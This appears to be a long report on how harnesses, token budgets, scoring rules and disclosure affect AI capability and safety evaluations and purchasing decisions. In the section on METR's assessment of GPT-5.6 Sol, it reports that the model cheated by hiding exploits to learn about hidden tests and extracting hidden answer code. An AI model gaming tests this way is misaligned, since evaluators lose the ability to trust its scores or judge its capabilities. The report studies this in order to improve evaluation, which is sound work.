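Low token budgets became more likely to give false reassurance around November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, explains that many earlier models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. Extra tokens helped them little, so a low limit was reasonable. Newer models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, a developer that tested only with the smaller budget would clear the model for release.

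Repeating a test narrows the range of plausible success rates only for the harness and budget tested. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower that limit to 3%.

How much a score overstates what users can do with a model depends on who they are. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of their target field and computing power. A harness that takes a team of specialists three months to tune may be within reach of an intelligence service but not of a lone criminal, so one score cannot describe what both could do.

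Budgets also vary more between attackers than between companies. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day has to keep each one cheap. Ord (2025) observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can pay for much more computation on each, so more models could produce a dangerous result.

Overstating a model's risk leads to restrictions that make it less useful for legitimate work, while false reassurance can give many people access to a dangerous tool. A developer should also be careful about dismissing a result because only experts could reproduce it, since anyone can download the experts' harness once somebody publishes it.

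### One model, three time horizons

The scoring rule can undermine a threshold test even if the harness and budget are adequate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
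| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness.

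METR considers none of the three figures robust, because all of them depend on which runs it identified as cheating and how it handled them. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks' measurements. Excluding the runs identified as cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

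The standard rule may also understate a model's ability, because it counts a run as a failure when the model cheated, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. That makes the rule cautious for showing that a model can do long tasks, but not for a release decision that depends on showing that it can't. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have been below it under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

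The harness may still have contributed to the gap between the three figures. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, but it did not report testing whether a different prompt would narrow the gap.

METR instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, places the model below even the High threshold in that area.

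This judgement seems reasonable, but it is less independent than a successful measurement would have been, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI, the company being assessed. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How evaluators look for a model's best performance

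AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, according to the list of posts in AISI's *Science of Evaluations*. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and cites research in which it improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training computation would have. In the order in which an experimenter would need them, its main steps are:

1. Establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study.
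2. Keep information about the final test out of the tuning, and allow for differences between the tasks used for each.
3. Improve the prompts and the harness. Find and fix egregious failures, make sure that the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
4. Relate the result to the skills and resources of different malicious actors.
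5. Report the results in a shared format, including the techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

In the third step, evaluators have to decide when to stop fixing failures. If they repair every failure on the test tasks, they will tune the harness to those tasks and overstate what the model can do elsewhere, but if they repair none, they may mistake a broken tool for a limit of the model. METR (2024) proposed a rule in its elicitation guidelines. Evaluators first try to overcome every important cause of failure on a separate set of development tasks, by training the model or improving the harness if necessary. In the final test, they correct only "spurious" failures, by patching them, rerunning the task or counting the run as a success, and leave failures that reflect a real limitation in the results.

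Evaluators have since put more weight on reading what the agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's approach, argues that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate alone how many more tasks the model would solve with further engineering. Two models may both score 0% even though one never understood the task and the other stopped one command short of solving it. Only the second model gives an evaluator a strong reason to try another harness.

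NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance separates grading, which should be the same for every model, from the conditions under which a model produces its answers. Evaluators who want to find a model's best performance may adapt the prompts and settings to that model, but they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

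This guidance does not cover agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing harnesses. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft until March 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Safety frameworks allow for incomplete elicitation but don't specify how incomplete it might be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's policy of treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. That principle is right, but it doesn't indicate how far the maximum might be above the measured score. The EU code's safety margin doesn't indicate this either.

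A developer can also act before it has a precise score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stepped up its work on safeguards partly because of the preliminary evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

### A harness that dropped part of the question

Release decisions also depend on how a model behaves, and a harness can distort tests of behaviour too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals. Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

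Two of the three harnesses, a ReAct loop and one in which a second copy of the model criticises the first, each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points. In the third, a map-reduce harness, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls handle the parts, and a final call combines the results. This harness lowered the share by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6% (95% interval for the drop 6.4 to 8.1).

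Gringras recorded what each call in this harness received. Half of the 150 questions traced arrived with markers of multiple-choice options. Among the calls that did the work, these markers appeared in none of the 150 first calls, three of the 148 second calls and five of the 125 third calls. The harness had passed on the parts of the question without the possible answers. The final call saw the options again, but had to choose between them using work done without them. A developer who had not checked the calls could easily have concluded that delegating work makes models less safe.

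To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every working call and ran 200 of the multiple-choice questions again.

| Model | Direct | Options dropped | Options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

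Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the models and none for Llama. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss but not all of it. The experiment can't show what caused the rest, because the restored prompt also added an instruction to consider the options.

Anyone who runs these benchmarks in this harness will see the drop, but it is poor evidence that the models would behave less safely for ordinary users, who rarely attach a list of possible answers to their requests. The questions also cover fairly mild problems. Gringras did not test for deception or for knowledge of weapons, so these results don't show how a harness would affect such tests.

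The map-reduce harness hardly changed the average score on the sycophancy questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A developer who relied on the average would have missed the large drop in Opus's score. Gringras also estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be useless or quite good. Gringras advises against basing a release decision on it.

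Software errors can be just as misleading. A faulty text-matching rule produced a 48-point gap that had nothing to do with the models, and Gringras found the error only by reading the raw answers next to their scores. Some of the study's figures have also changed. An earlier forum post about it, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported that models scored 16.2 points lower on the bias benchmark in multiple-choice form than in open-ended form. The October version of the paper gives 4.8 points.

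Evaluators should therefore check what reached the model before attributing a change in a safety score to a change in the model. The same fault in a test of dangerous capabilities would falsely reassure them. If the harness doesn't give the model the target machine's address, the attack will fail however capable the model is.

### When the product changes after the test

A product can get worse while its model stays the same, as Claude Code did in the spring of 2026. Users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products.

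- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower performance in return for much faster responses. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
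- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's developer API was unaffected, so someone who tested Opus 4.6 through it in early April would have got normal results while many Claude Code users had a worse product. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

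Faults in the systems that serve a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. In both episodes, Anthropic initially found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

These failures reduced Claude's quality, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they made it dangerous. A change that only weakens the product is no reason to retest it against a capability threshold, because the earlier estimate of its maximum capability still holds. It is a reason to repeat tests of behaviour, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may forget why it had decided to leave a certain database alone. Default settings also matter for behaviour, since most Claude Code users kept the medium effort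 default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. A developer should therefore test for dangerous capabilities at the highest available setting and for everyday behaviour at the default.

Sometimes a product also becomes stronger after release, as Claude Code did when Anthropic raised the default effort for Opus 4.6 from medium back to high. The following changes should trigger at least some new tests.

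| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model weights or further training | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Higher maximum effort, token limit or context window | Capabilities at the new limit |
| New tools, permissions or network access | Capabilities and behaviour |
| Weaker filters or wider access to restricted functions | Safeguards and behaviour |
| New system prompt, default effort or rule for trimming the history | Behaviour in the actual product, including long and resumed sessions |
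| New hardware or serving software | A small fixed set of tasks, compared with earlier results |
| A much better public harness or much cheaper tokens | Capabilities, even if the product has not changed |

Repeating a full threshold assessment after every prompt edit would be impractical. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. It gradually rolls out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. Developers could test safety the same way, and repeat the full assessment when a change raises the limits on what the model can do.

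### Should thresholds include a budget?

Several laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to determine whether it needs extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. OpenAI's approach to capability thresholds doesn't depend on compute thresholds, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in the EU, does use them.

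Computation at inference weakens the link between training computation and capability. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that using ten times the computation per task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the training computation. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly estimates from benchmark data that 25 times the inference computation (1.4 orders of magnitude) can replace a tenfold increase in training computation. This rate is rough, since in the example behind it the smaller model needed only about 14 times as many tokens to match the larger one (1.6 million against 111,300).

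On these figures, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, could match one at the threshold if it used 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla still thinks training thresholds are useful, because the gains from extra tokens level off and models with more training do better at any budget. He proposes allowing for the possible jump in capability when setting the threshold.

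AISI wants policymakers to base test-result thresholds on estimates of a model's ceiling instead of its score at one fixed budget. A regulator could go further and write a minimum budget into the threshold. Developers could then no longer stay below a threshold by running the test on a small budget, and results from different developers would be easier to compare.

The cost is manageable for large developers. In the joint study with Irregular, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, far less than the worst case of $21,300 calculated earlier.

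The lack of a natural upper limit on the budget is harder to deal with. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, or about 5.4 points per doubling in its example of a rise from 5% to 30%. Gaining another 5.4 points would require a limit of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would require 200 million. Ruiloba Portilla finds plateaus, but several of his benchmarks consist of questions a model can answer without hours of work. The right budget probably differs between fields, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest less benefit from very large budgets in some software tasks.

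Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because attempts with a tiny budget rarely succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as more money gointo hopeless runs. Evaluators might stop raising the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That shows the cheapest way to succeed, which helps in judging whether an attack would be economical, but an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay far more.

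A threshold that sets a budget per attempt would also have to set the number of attempts. In AISI's example, if every run uses its whole budget, an attacker could make 25 short runs with the 50 million tokens of one long run. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success on every task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But if the 5% average comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, 25 attempts would still solve only 5% of the tasks. Evaluators would therefore have to report results task by task.

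A workable rule could start from what a given type of attacker can afford, $b_U$, and use the slope of the curve to set the safety margin. If $g$ is the gain per doubling at the end of the tested range, the margin for an insufficient budget is roughly

$$\delta_b=g\,\log_2\!\frac{b_U}{b_{\text{test}}}.$$

If a model scores 30% at 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 points per doubling, the margin for an attacker who can use 200 million tokens is about 11 points. That brings the score to about 41%, so the developer should treat a threshold of 40% as reached. The formula assumes that the gain per doubling stays the same, and it doesn't account for a better harness, which would need a separate margin.

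Whoever sets $b_U$ will have to revise it often. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of AI performance falls by a median factor of 73 per year. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to about 32,000. Even at the lowest rate, a run that cost an attacker $1,000 one year would cost less than $40 the next, so a fixed token limit in a law could be too low before the law took effect.

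## How can one choose well when the harness matters?

The same runs can rank finished systems reliably but models unreliably, so an evaluator has to know which decision a test is for before designing it. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to specify what a score should mean, find out what limits its reliability for that purpose, and spend their money on addressing that limit.

| Decision | What to run | Budget per task | Result needed |
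|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a finished product | The exact products on the shortlist | What the buyer will pay in use | Success and cost on the buyer's own tasks |
| Choosing a model to build on | Each model in several harnesses | A range of likely budgets | A ranking that holds across harnesses |
| Releasing a model | The strongest harnesses the evaluators can build | The most that likely users could spend | An estimate of the model's maximum ability |

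A buyer of finished products has the easiest task. If Claude Code with one model beats Codex with another on the buyer's work, the buyer doesn't need to know whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

A team that has not yet written its harness needs to know whether a model's lead would hold in a different harness. In the earlier example, where using one harness limited the reliability of a ranking to 0.5, testing the models in four harnesses would raise the limit to 0.8. Once the team has its own harness, it should compare models in that harness.

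A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its best performance rather than its average across harnesses, and so should follow an elicitation protocol like AISI's.

### Locked-harness and factorial evaluation

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. A locked-harness evaluation runs every model in the same specified harness. A factorial evaluation runs each of several models in several harnesses, so that the evaluator can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

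Locking the harness takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the results are valid only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. If an evaluator had locked the Mac desktop test to screenshots, every model would have been treated identically, yet GPT-5.4 would still have come out well ahead of Claude, the reverse of their order in OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a locked harness doesn't show what a better one would add. Locking works best when the harness closely resembles the one the models will run in.

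The smallest factorial evaluation has two models and two harnesses. The order of the tasks, the computing environment, the grading script, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same throughout. The evaluator can then estimate how far the gap between models A and B depends on the harness:

$$I=[S(A,h_1)-S(B,h_1)]-[S(A,h_2)-S(B,h_2)].$$

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how much scores vary across harnesses and across models, how many pairs of models change order, and a measure of the interaction called partial eta squared:

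$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}.$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squares, the part of the total variation in scores that the analysis assigns to one source. They warn that this measure is too high in small grids, and that a large value does not always mean that the best model changes with the harness. For a company, the gap between the models in each harness, with its interval, is easier to use.

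Factorial tests can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues' whole grid of 1,800 runs cost $216 in model fees. Estimating $I$ precisely is harder. $I$ is the difference between two gaps, so if their errors are independent, its variance is twice that of one gap. Estimating it as precisely as a single gap then takes twice as many tasks. Each task also needs four runs instead of two, so the total number of runs is four times as large.

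A deeper objection is that two or three harnesses are not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how different two harnesses are, so the measured variance depends on which ones the evaluator chose. This weakens any general claim about a model, but it hardly matters to a company that will deploy one of the two harnesses it tested.

In both designs, the evaluator has to decide what else to hold fixed. Lewis changed only one package of settings and kept the tasks, model weights, context capacity, tools, serving setup, grader and harness code the same. A company replacing a model may instead want to adapt the harness to each model, spending the same number of days on each and using tasks that it leaves out of the final test.

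### From a shortlist to a decision

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs in its own code. It should first write down what it is deciding, how much it will let the agent spend on each bug, and what a failed attempt costs. If it sets these figures after seeing the results, it can easily choose them to favour the system it already likes.

Public scores are good enough for making a shortlist, provided the company doesn't exclude models over small differences in score. The *ShellBench* estimates suggest that the match between model and harness alone can shift the gap between two models by about seven points. A model five points behind the leader in someone else's harness therefore belongs on the list, especially if it is cheaper.

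The company then needs tasks that resemble its own work and that no model has seen. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%, while leading scores on SWE-bench Verified exceeded 70%. The acceptance rates and benchmark scores cover different work, and a maintainer may reject a change for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Even so, the company should not expect the benchmark's success rate in its own codebase.

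**Building the tasks.** Arjmandi turned past changes to four private codebases into 179 tasks with hidden tests. Before any scored run, he checked that the known fix passed each test and that the unrepaired code failed, which exposed one defective fix. A review of the task descriptions led to corrections in 51 of them. About 30 tasks also required the agent to use exact internal names, which lowered success rates regardless of how hard the bug was. Arjmandi did not record which ones, so he cannot check whether they favoured one harness. A company can make this check possible by labelling such tasks as it writes them.

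The evaluation tasks should be a random sample of the expected work, or at least have the same mix. Arjmandi oversampled tasks on which two systems disagreed, which suits a study of their differences but distorts estimates of the success rates a buyer would see.

**Running the test.** Every system should attempt every task with the budget it will have in deployment, and the runs of different systems should be mixed together over the same days. Partial results can be misleading. When Arjmandi's main experiment stopped at its spending limit, with 454 runs graded, the four systems with the strongest models had success rates about five points higher than in the final results, probably because slow runs had not finished.

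Rerunning at least one system shows how much scores vary when nothing changes. The company should also decide in advance how to grade a run that hits the time limit. The slower harness in Arjmandi's test often left a correct patch behind when time ran out, which helps a team that reviews patches overnight but not a developer waiting for the agent.

Reading the logs can reveal when agents succeed or fail for the wrong reasons. Most of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents in Liu and Han's early runs succeeded by fetching the published fix. During Arjmandi's screening, the OpenAI account ran out of credit and 72 consecutive runs of GPT-5.5 ended in errors. He reran them, but an automatic report would have counted them as failures of the model.

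The logs should record what the harness did as well as what the model wrote. Arjmandi tested whether a lower limit on the length of tool results would save money, but could not interpret the outcome because the logs did not show whether any result had reached the limit.

**Adding up the cost.** Some software counts cached tokens as part of the input, and some reports them separately. In Arjmandi's example, a run had 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 written to it. His original program counted the cached tokens twice and recorded 1,950.

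He checked the corrected figures against the money that had left his accounts. For OpenAI, the two agreed to within 4%. For Anthropic, more than a quarter of the spending had no matching record. The neutral harness cost between 0.7 and 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own, depending on which harness had caused the unmatched spending. A company that compares costs using only its logs could rank two systems in the wrong order.

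After choosing, the company should keep some tasks for later tests. Testing every update is unrealistic because popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. In that study, with the same model, 35 consecutive releases of one harness nearly doubled token use without significantly improving the score. The company could stay on one version, test again before upgrading, and check the cost as carefully as the success rate.

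### How many tasks does a comparison need?

In a paired test, both systems attempt the same tasks, so the difficulty of each task cancels out and only the tasks on which they differ affect the gap. With one run per system and task, the difference on a task is +1, 0 or −1. If $q$ is the share of tasks with different results and the systems are nearly level, the variance of that difference is about $q$. The 95% interval around the measured gap then extends to either side by

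$$w\approx1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{3.84\,q}{w^2}.$$

Halving $w$ takes four times as many tasks, because $w$ shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks $n$. The table applies the formula to three observed values of $q$.

| Comparison | Tasks with different results | Tasks for ±10 points | Tasks for ±5 points | Tasks for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
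| Two products, Arjmandi's full set | 9% | 36 | 144 | 900 |
| Two harnesses, Liu and Han's hardest tasks | 13% | 50 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Two models, Liu and Han's hardest tasks | 26% | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |

The same reasoning applies to Arjmandi's comparison of two harnesses with Claude Opus 4.8, where 80 tasks with two runs per harness gave an interval of 8.75 points either side. Narrowing it to two points would take

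$$80\times\left(\frac{8.75}{2}\right)^2\approx1{,}530$$

tasks. With GPT-5.5, the two harnesses disagreed less and the interval was about 5.65 points either side, so 640 tasks would be enough. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because Arjmandi had selected extra tasks on which systems disagreed.

A test with an interval of ±2 points will detect a real two-point lead only about half of the time. In the Opus comparison, detecting such a lead 80% of the time would take about 3,100 tasks.

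Finding enough suitable tasks can be harder than paying for the runs. The four runs in the Opus comparison cost $8 to $12 per task in total, depending on whether one uses the logs or the account balance. At that rate, 1,530 tasks would cost about $12,000 to $19,000, which a large company could afford, but four production codebases supplied only 179 suitable tasks.

Repeating each task is a partial substitute. If the true gap between two systems varies between tasks with variance $\tau^2$, and luck adds a variance of $\sigma^2$ to each paired attempt, then $k$ attempts per task give a squared standard error of

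$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right).$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), which used between 482 and 498 tasks, the smallest difference that could be detected 80% of the time fell from 1.19 to 1.42 points with four attempts per task to 0.88 to 1.14 points with eight. That is a reduction of a fifth to a quarter, close to the 29% expected if all the noise were luck. But repeats cannot show how the systems would do on a kind of bug missing from the test.

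### Choosing between near-equals

Most companies will have only one or two hundred tasks, so the confidence interval will be too wide to show which system is better. They can still choose well, because they only need to know whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Here is an invented result for the company with the bugs, which has tested two systems on 200 tasks. Each failed attempt costs the company $20 of an engineer's time.

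| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 124 (62%) | 132 (66%) |
| Solved by this system alone | 16 | 24 |
| Average cost per task | $1.10 | $2.30 |

Y leads by four points, with an interval from −2.2 to +10.2. It costs $1.20 more per task, so by the formula from the section on budgets it needs a lead of 1.20/20, or six points, to be worth the money. The interval includes six, so we can't tell from this test whether Y is worth the extra cost.

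However, choosing X risks the smaller loss. If Y's true lead is 10.2 points, choosing X costs the company $0.84 per task, whereas if Y is 2.2 points worse, choosing Y costs $1.64. X is also cheaper overall on the measured gap. With 3,000 bugs a year, the company risks losing about $2,500 a year by choosing X. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 1,900 tasks, and writing the 1,700 more needed would almost certainly cost more than it could save.

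When the systems also cost about the same, the company can choose between them on speed or risk. In Arjmandi's test, Opus had nearly the same success rate in both harnesses, but its median run took 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 seconds in the neutral one. For work with serious consequences, the company might instead prefer the system whose failures do less damage.

A small test can find no significant difference between systems that are far apart, so that result is not enough to call them equally accurate. Liu and Han set margins of two, three and five points, and count two harnesses as close only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin. On their larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons of two harnesses with the same model met the five-point margin. Arjmandi's comparison with Opus would not have met it, although the measured gap was barely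 one point. In a case like that, a company may still pick the cheaper system, but it should base that choice on the possible losses, not on an assumption that the success rates are the same.

### Spending an evaluation budget

Someone who wants to rank models by general ability can save money by testing them less thoroughly on more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate what different versions of the nine-benchmark test would cost.

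| Design | Projected cost |
|---|---|
| All tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Over $47,000 |
| Balanced selection with comparable reliability | About $19,000 |
| About 14 tasks per benchmark, reliability about 0.71 | $8,144 |

The smallest design saves about 83%, although its target is looser. By the earlier calculation, a ranking with a reliability of 0.71 puts about 18% of random pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 17% at 0.75. Few decisions about general ability would justify spending thousands of dollars on that difference. These figures are projections from a statistical model, based on the assumptions that the benchmarks are similarly informative and cost nothing extra to set up. The benchmarks are not equally informative, since leaving out CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty more than leaving out any other.

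Pooling works by averaging out each model's strengths on particular benchmarks, but for a buyer with one kind of work, those strengths are part of what the test should measure. A bank that needs an agent to reconcile payments wants the model that is unusually good at that, even if it is mediocre at web browsing and chemistry. Averaging over nine benchmarks would remove that advantage. The bank should spend its money on testing models on more payment tasks in its own harness, and use the pooled ranking only to draw up a shortlist.

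An evaluator can also save money by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. The tool keeps sampling where results are uncertain and stops where they are clear, instead of repeating every task equally often.

The tool tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate, for each task and for the group of tasks. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The group estimate comes from a statistical model that accounts for some tasks having more attempts than others.

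In AISI's tests, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. The benchmarks included mathematics problems, science questions and writing tasks, so optstop may cut a smaller share of runs in agent tests. AISI acknowledges that the reduction also depends on how many repeats the evaluator had planned. A laboratory that plans 20 attempts at every task may be able to drop many of them, but a company that runs 80 tasks twice has little to cut.

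Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. If a model breaks into a network in 2% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, and a long series of failures looks like a precise estimate of zero. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. For a release decision, an evaluator might reasonably turn off early stopping for the most dangerous tasks.

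A buyer comparing two systems should set its precision target for the gap between their scores, because the gap may be uncertain even when each score is precise. The buyer should also avoid stopping as soon as its preferred system leads, since repeated checks make it more likely that a lead will appear by chance. It is safer to stop when the interval around the gap is narrow enough, because that rule doesn't depend on which system is ahead.

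AISI suggests trying the tool on a completed evaluation first, then running it in a "shadow mode" that reports what it would have saved, and only then letting it stop runs. The tasks have to be in random order, or the early results will depend on which tasks came first. Pilditch describes the full statistical method in *Knowing When to Stop*.

### What should a published score disclose?

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" that describes the harness in seven categories. Gorinova and colleagues, all at the software company Tessl, propose a shorter list that leaderboards would require from every submitter. The table compares what the two lists explicitly ask for.

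| Item | Zhang and colleagues | Gorinova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not part of the card | Which model |
| Harness | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule, permissions | Version |
| Tools | List, format and error messages | Not listed separately |
| Context | Size limit, shortening, retrieval, memory | Not listed separately |
| Budget | Time limits and maximum steps | Not listed |
| Environment | Runtime, isolation, file and network access | A hash of the environment |
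| Tasks | Not part of the card | Dataset version |
| Logs | What the harness records, and in what format | Not listed |
| Evidence about the harness | A separate grid of models and harnesses | At least one test that changes something other than the model |

A hash, a short fingerprint of a set of files, shows whether two evaluators used identical environments, but not how the environments differed. The version number of an open-source harness is more useful, because readers can look up that version's tools and its rules for shortening the history. For a closed product or a company's internal harness, only something like Zhang and colleagues' card would provide those details.

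Neither list explicitly includes the token or dollar limit, the average cost per task, the number of attempts, the provider that served the model or the tasks the evaluator dropped. Any of these can change a comparison. A combined list with these items added would fill only about a page, and most of the entries would stay the same from one benchmark to the next.

The draft AI 800-2 from NIST, the American standards agency, covers a wider range of practices. Its three main parts deal with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST addresses it mainly to technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI, but also intends it to inform purchasing decisions. The guidance is voluntary. NIST released the initial draft on 30 January 2026, and there appears to be no final version yet. NAAIMES (2026) already refers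 readers to the draft for advice on evaluating agents.

NIST has since started work that may help buyers more directly. In August 2026 it opened a second draft for comment, which describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, including of agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST is also setting up a programme to test models on data they have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that handle images and text, so it won't immediately help someone choosing a coding agent.

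Some leaderboards already disclose part of the information these proposals would require. The Terminal-Bench entries that Gorinova and colleagues reproduce name both the model and the harness, and all but one of the nine include a margin of error. They show that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode and 58.0% in Claude Code. If the leaderboard listed only models, it would have to show one of those scores or their average.

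However, Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop a developer from trying many harnesses and submitting the one that most favours its model. The card would describe that harness accurately but omit the other attempts. Leaderboard operators could counter this by asking how many configurations the developer tried, or by running the final test themselves on hidden tasks.

The studies described so far do not measure whether disclosure or private testing leads to better choices. Hardy and colleagues come closest, since their pooled ranking predicted results on outside benchmarks better than a simple average did, but they did not test whether it improved purchasing decisions. A direct test would follow companies for some months after they chose a system. Each company would record which system it would have bought on public scores alone, then randomly split incoming work between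 that system and the one it chose.
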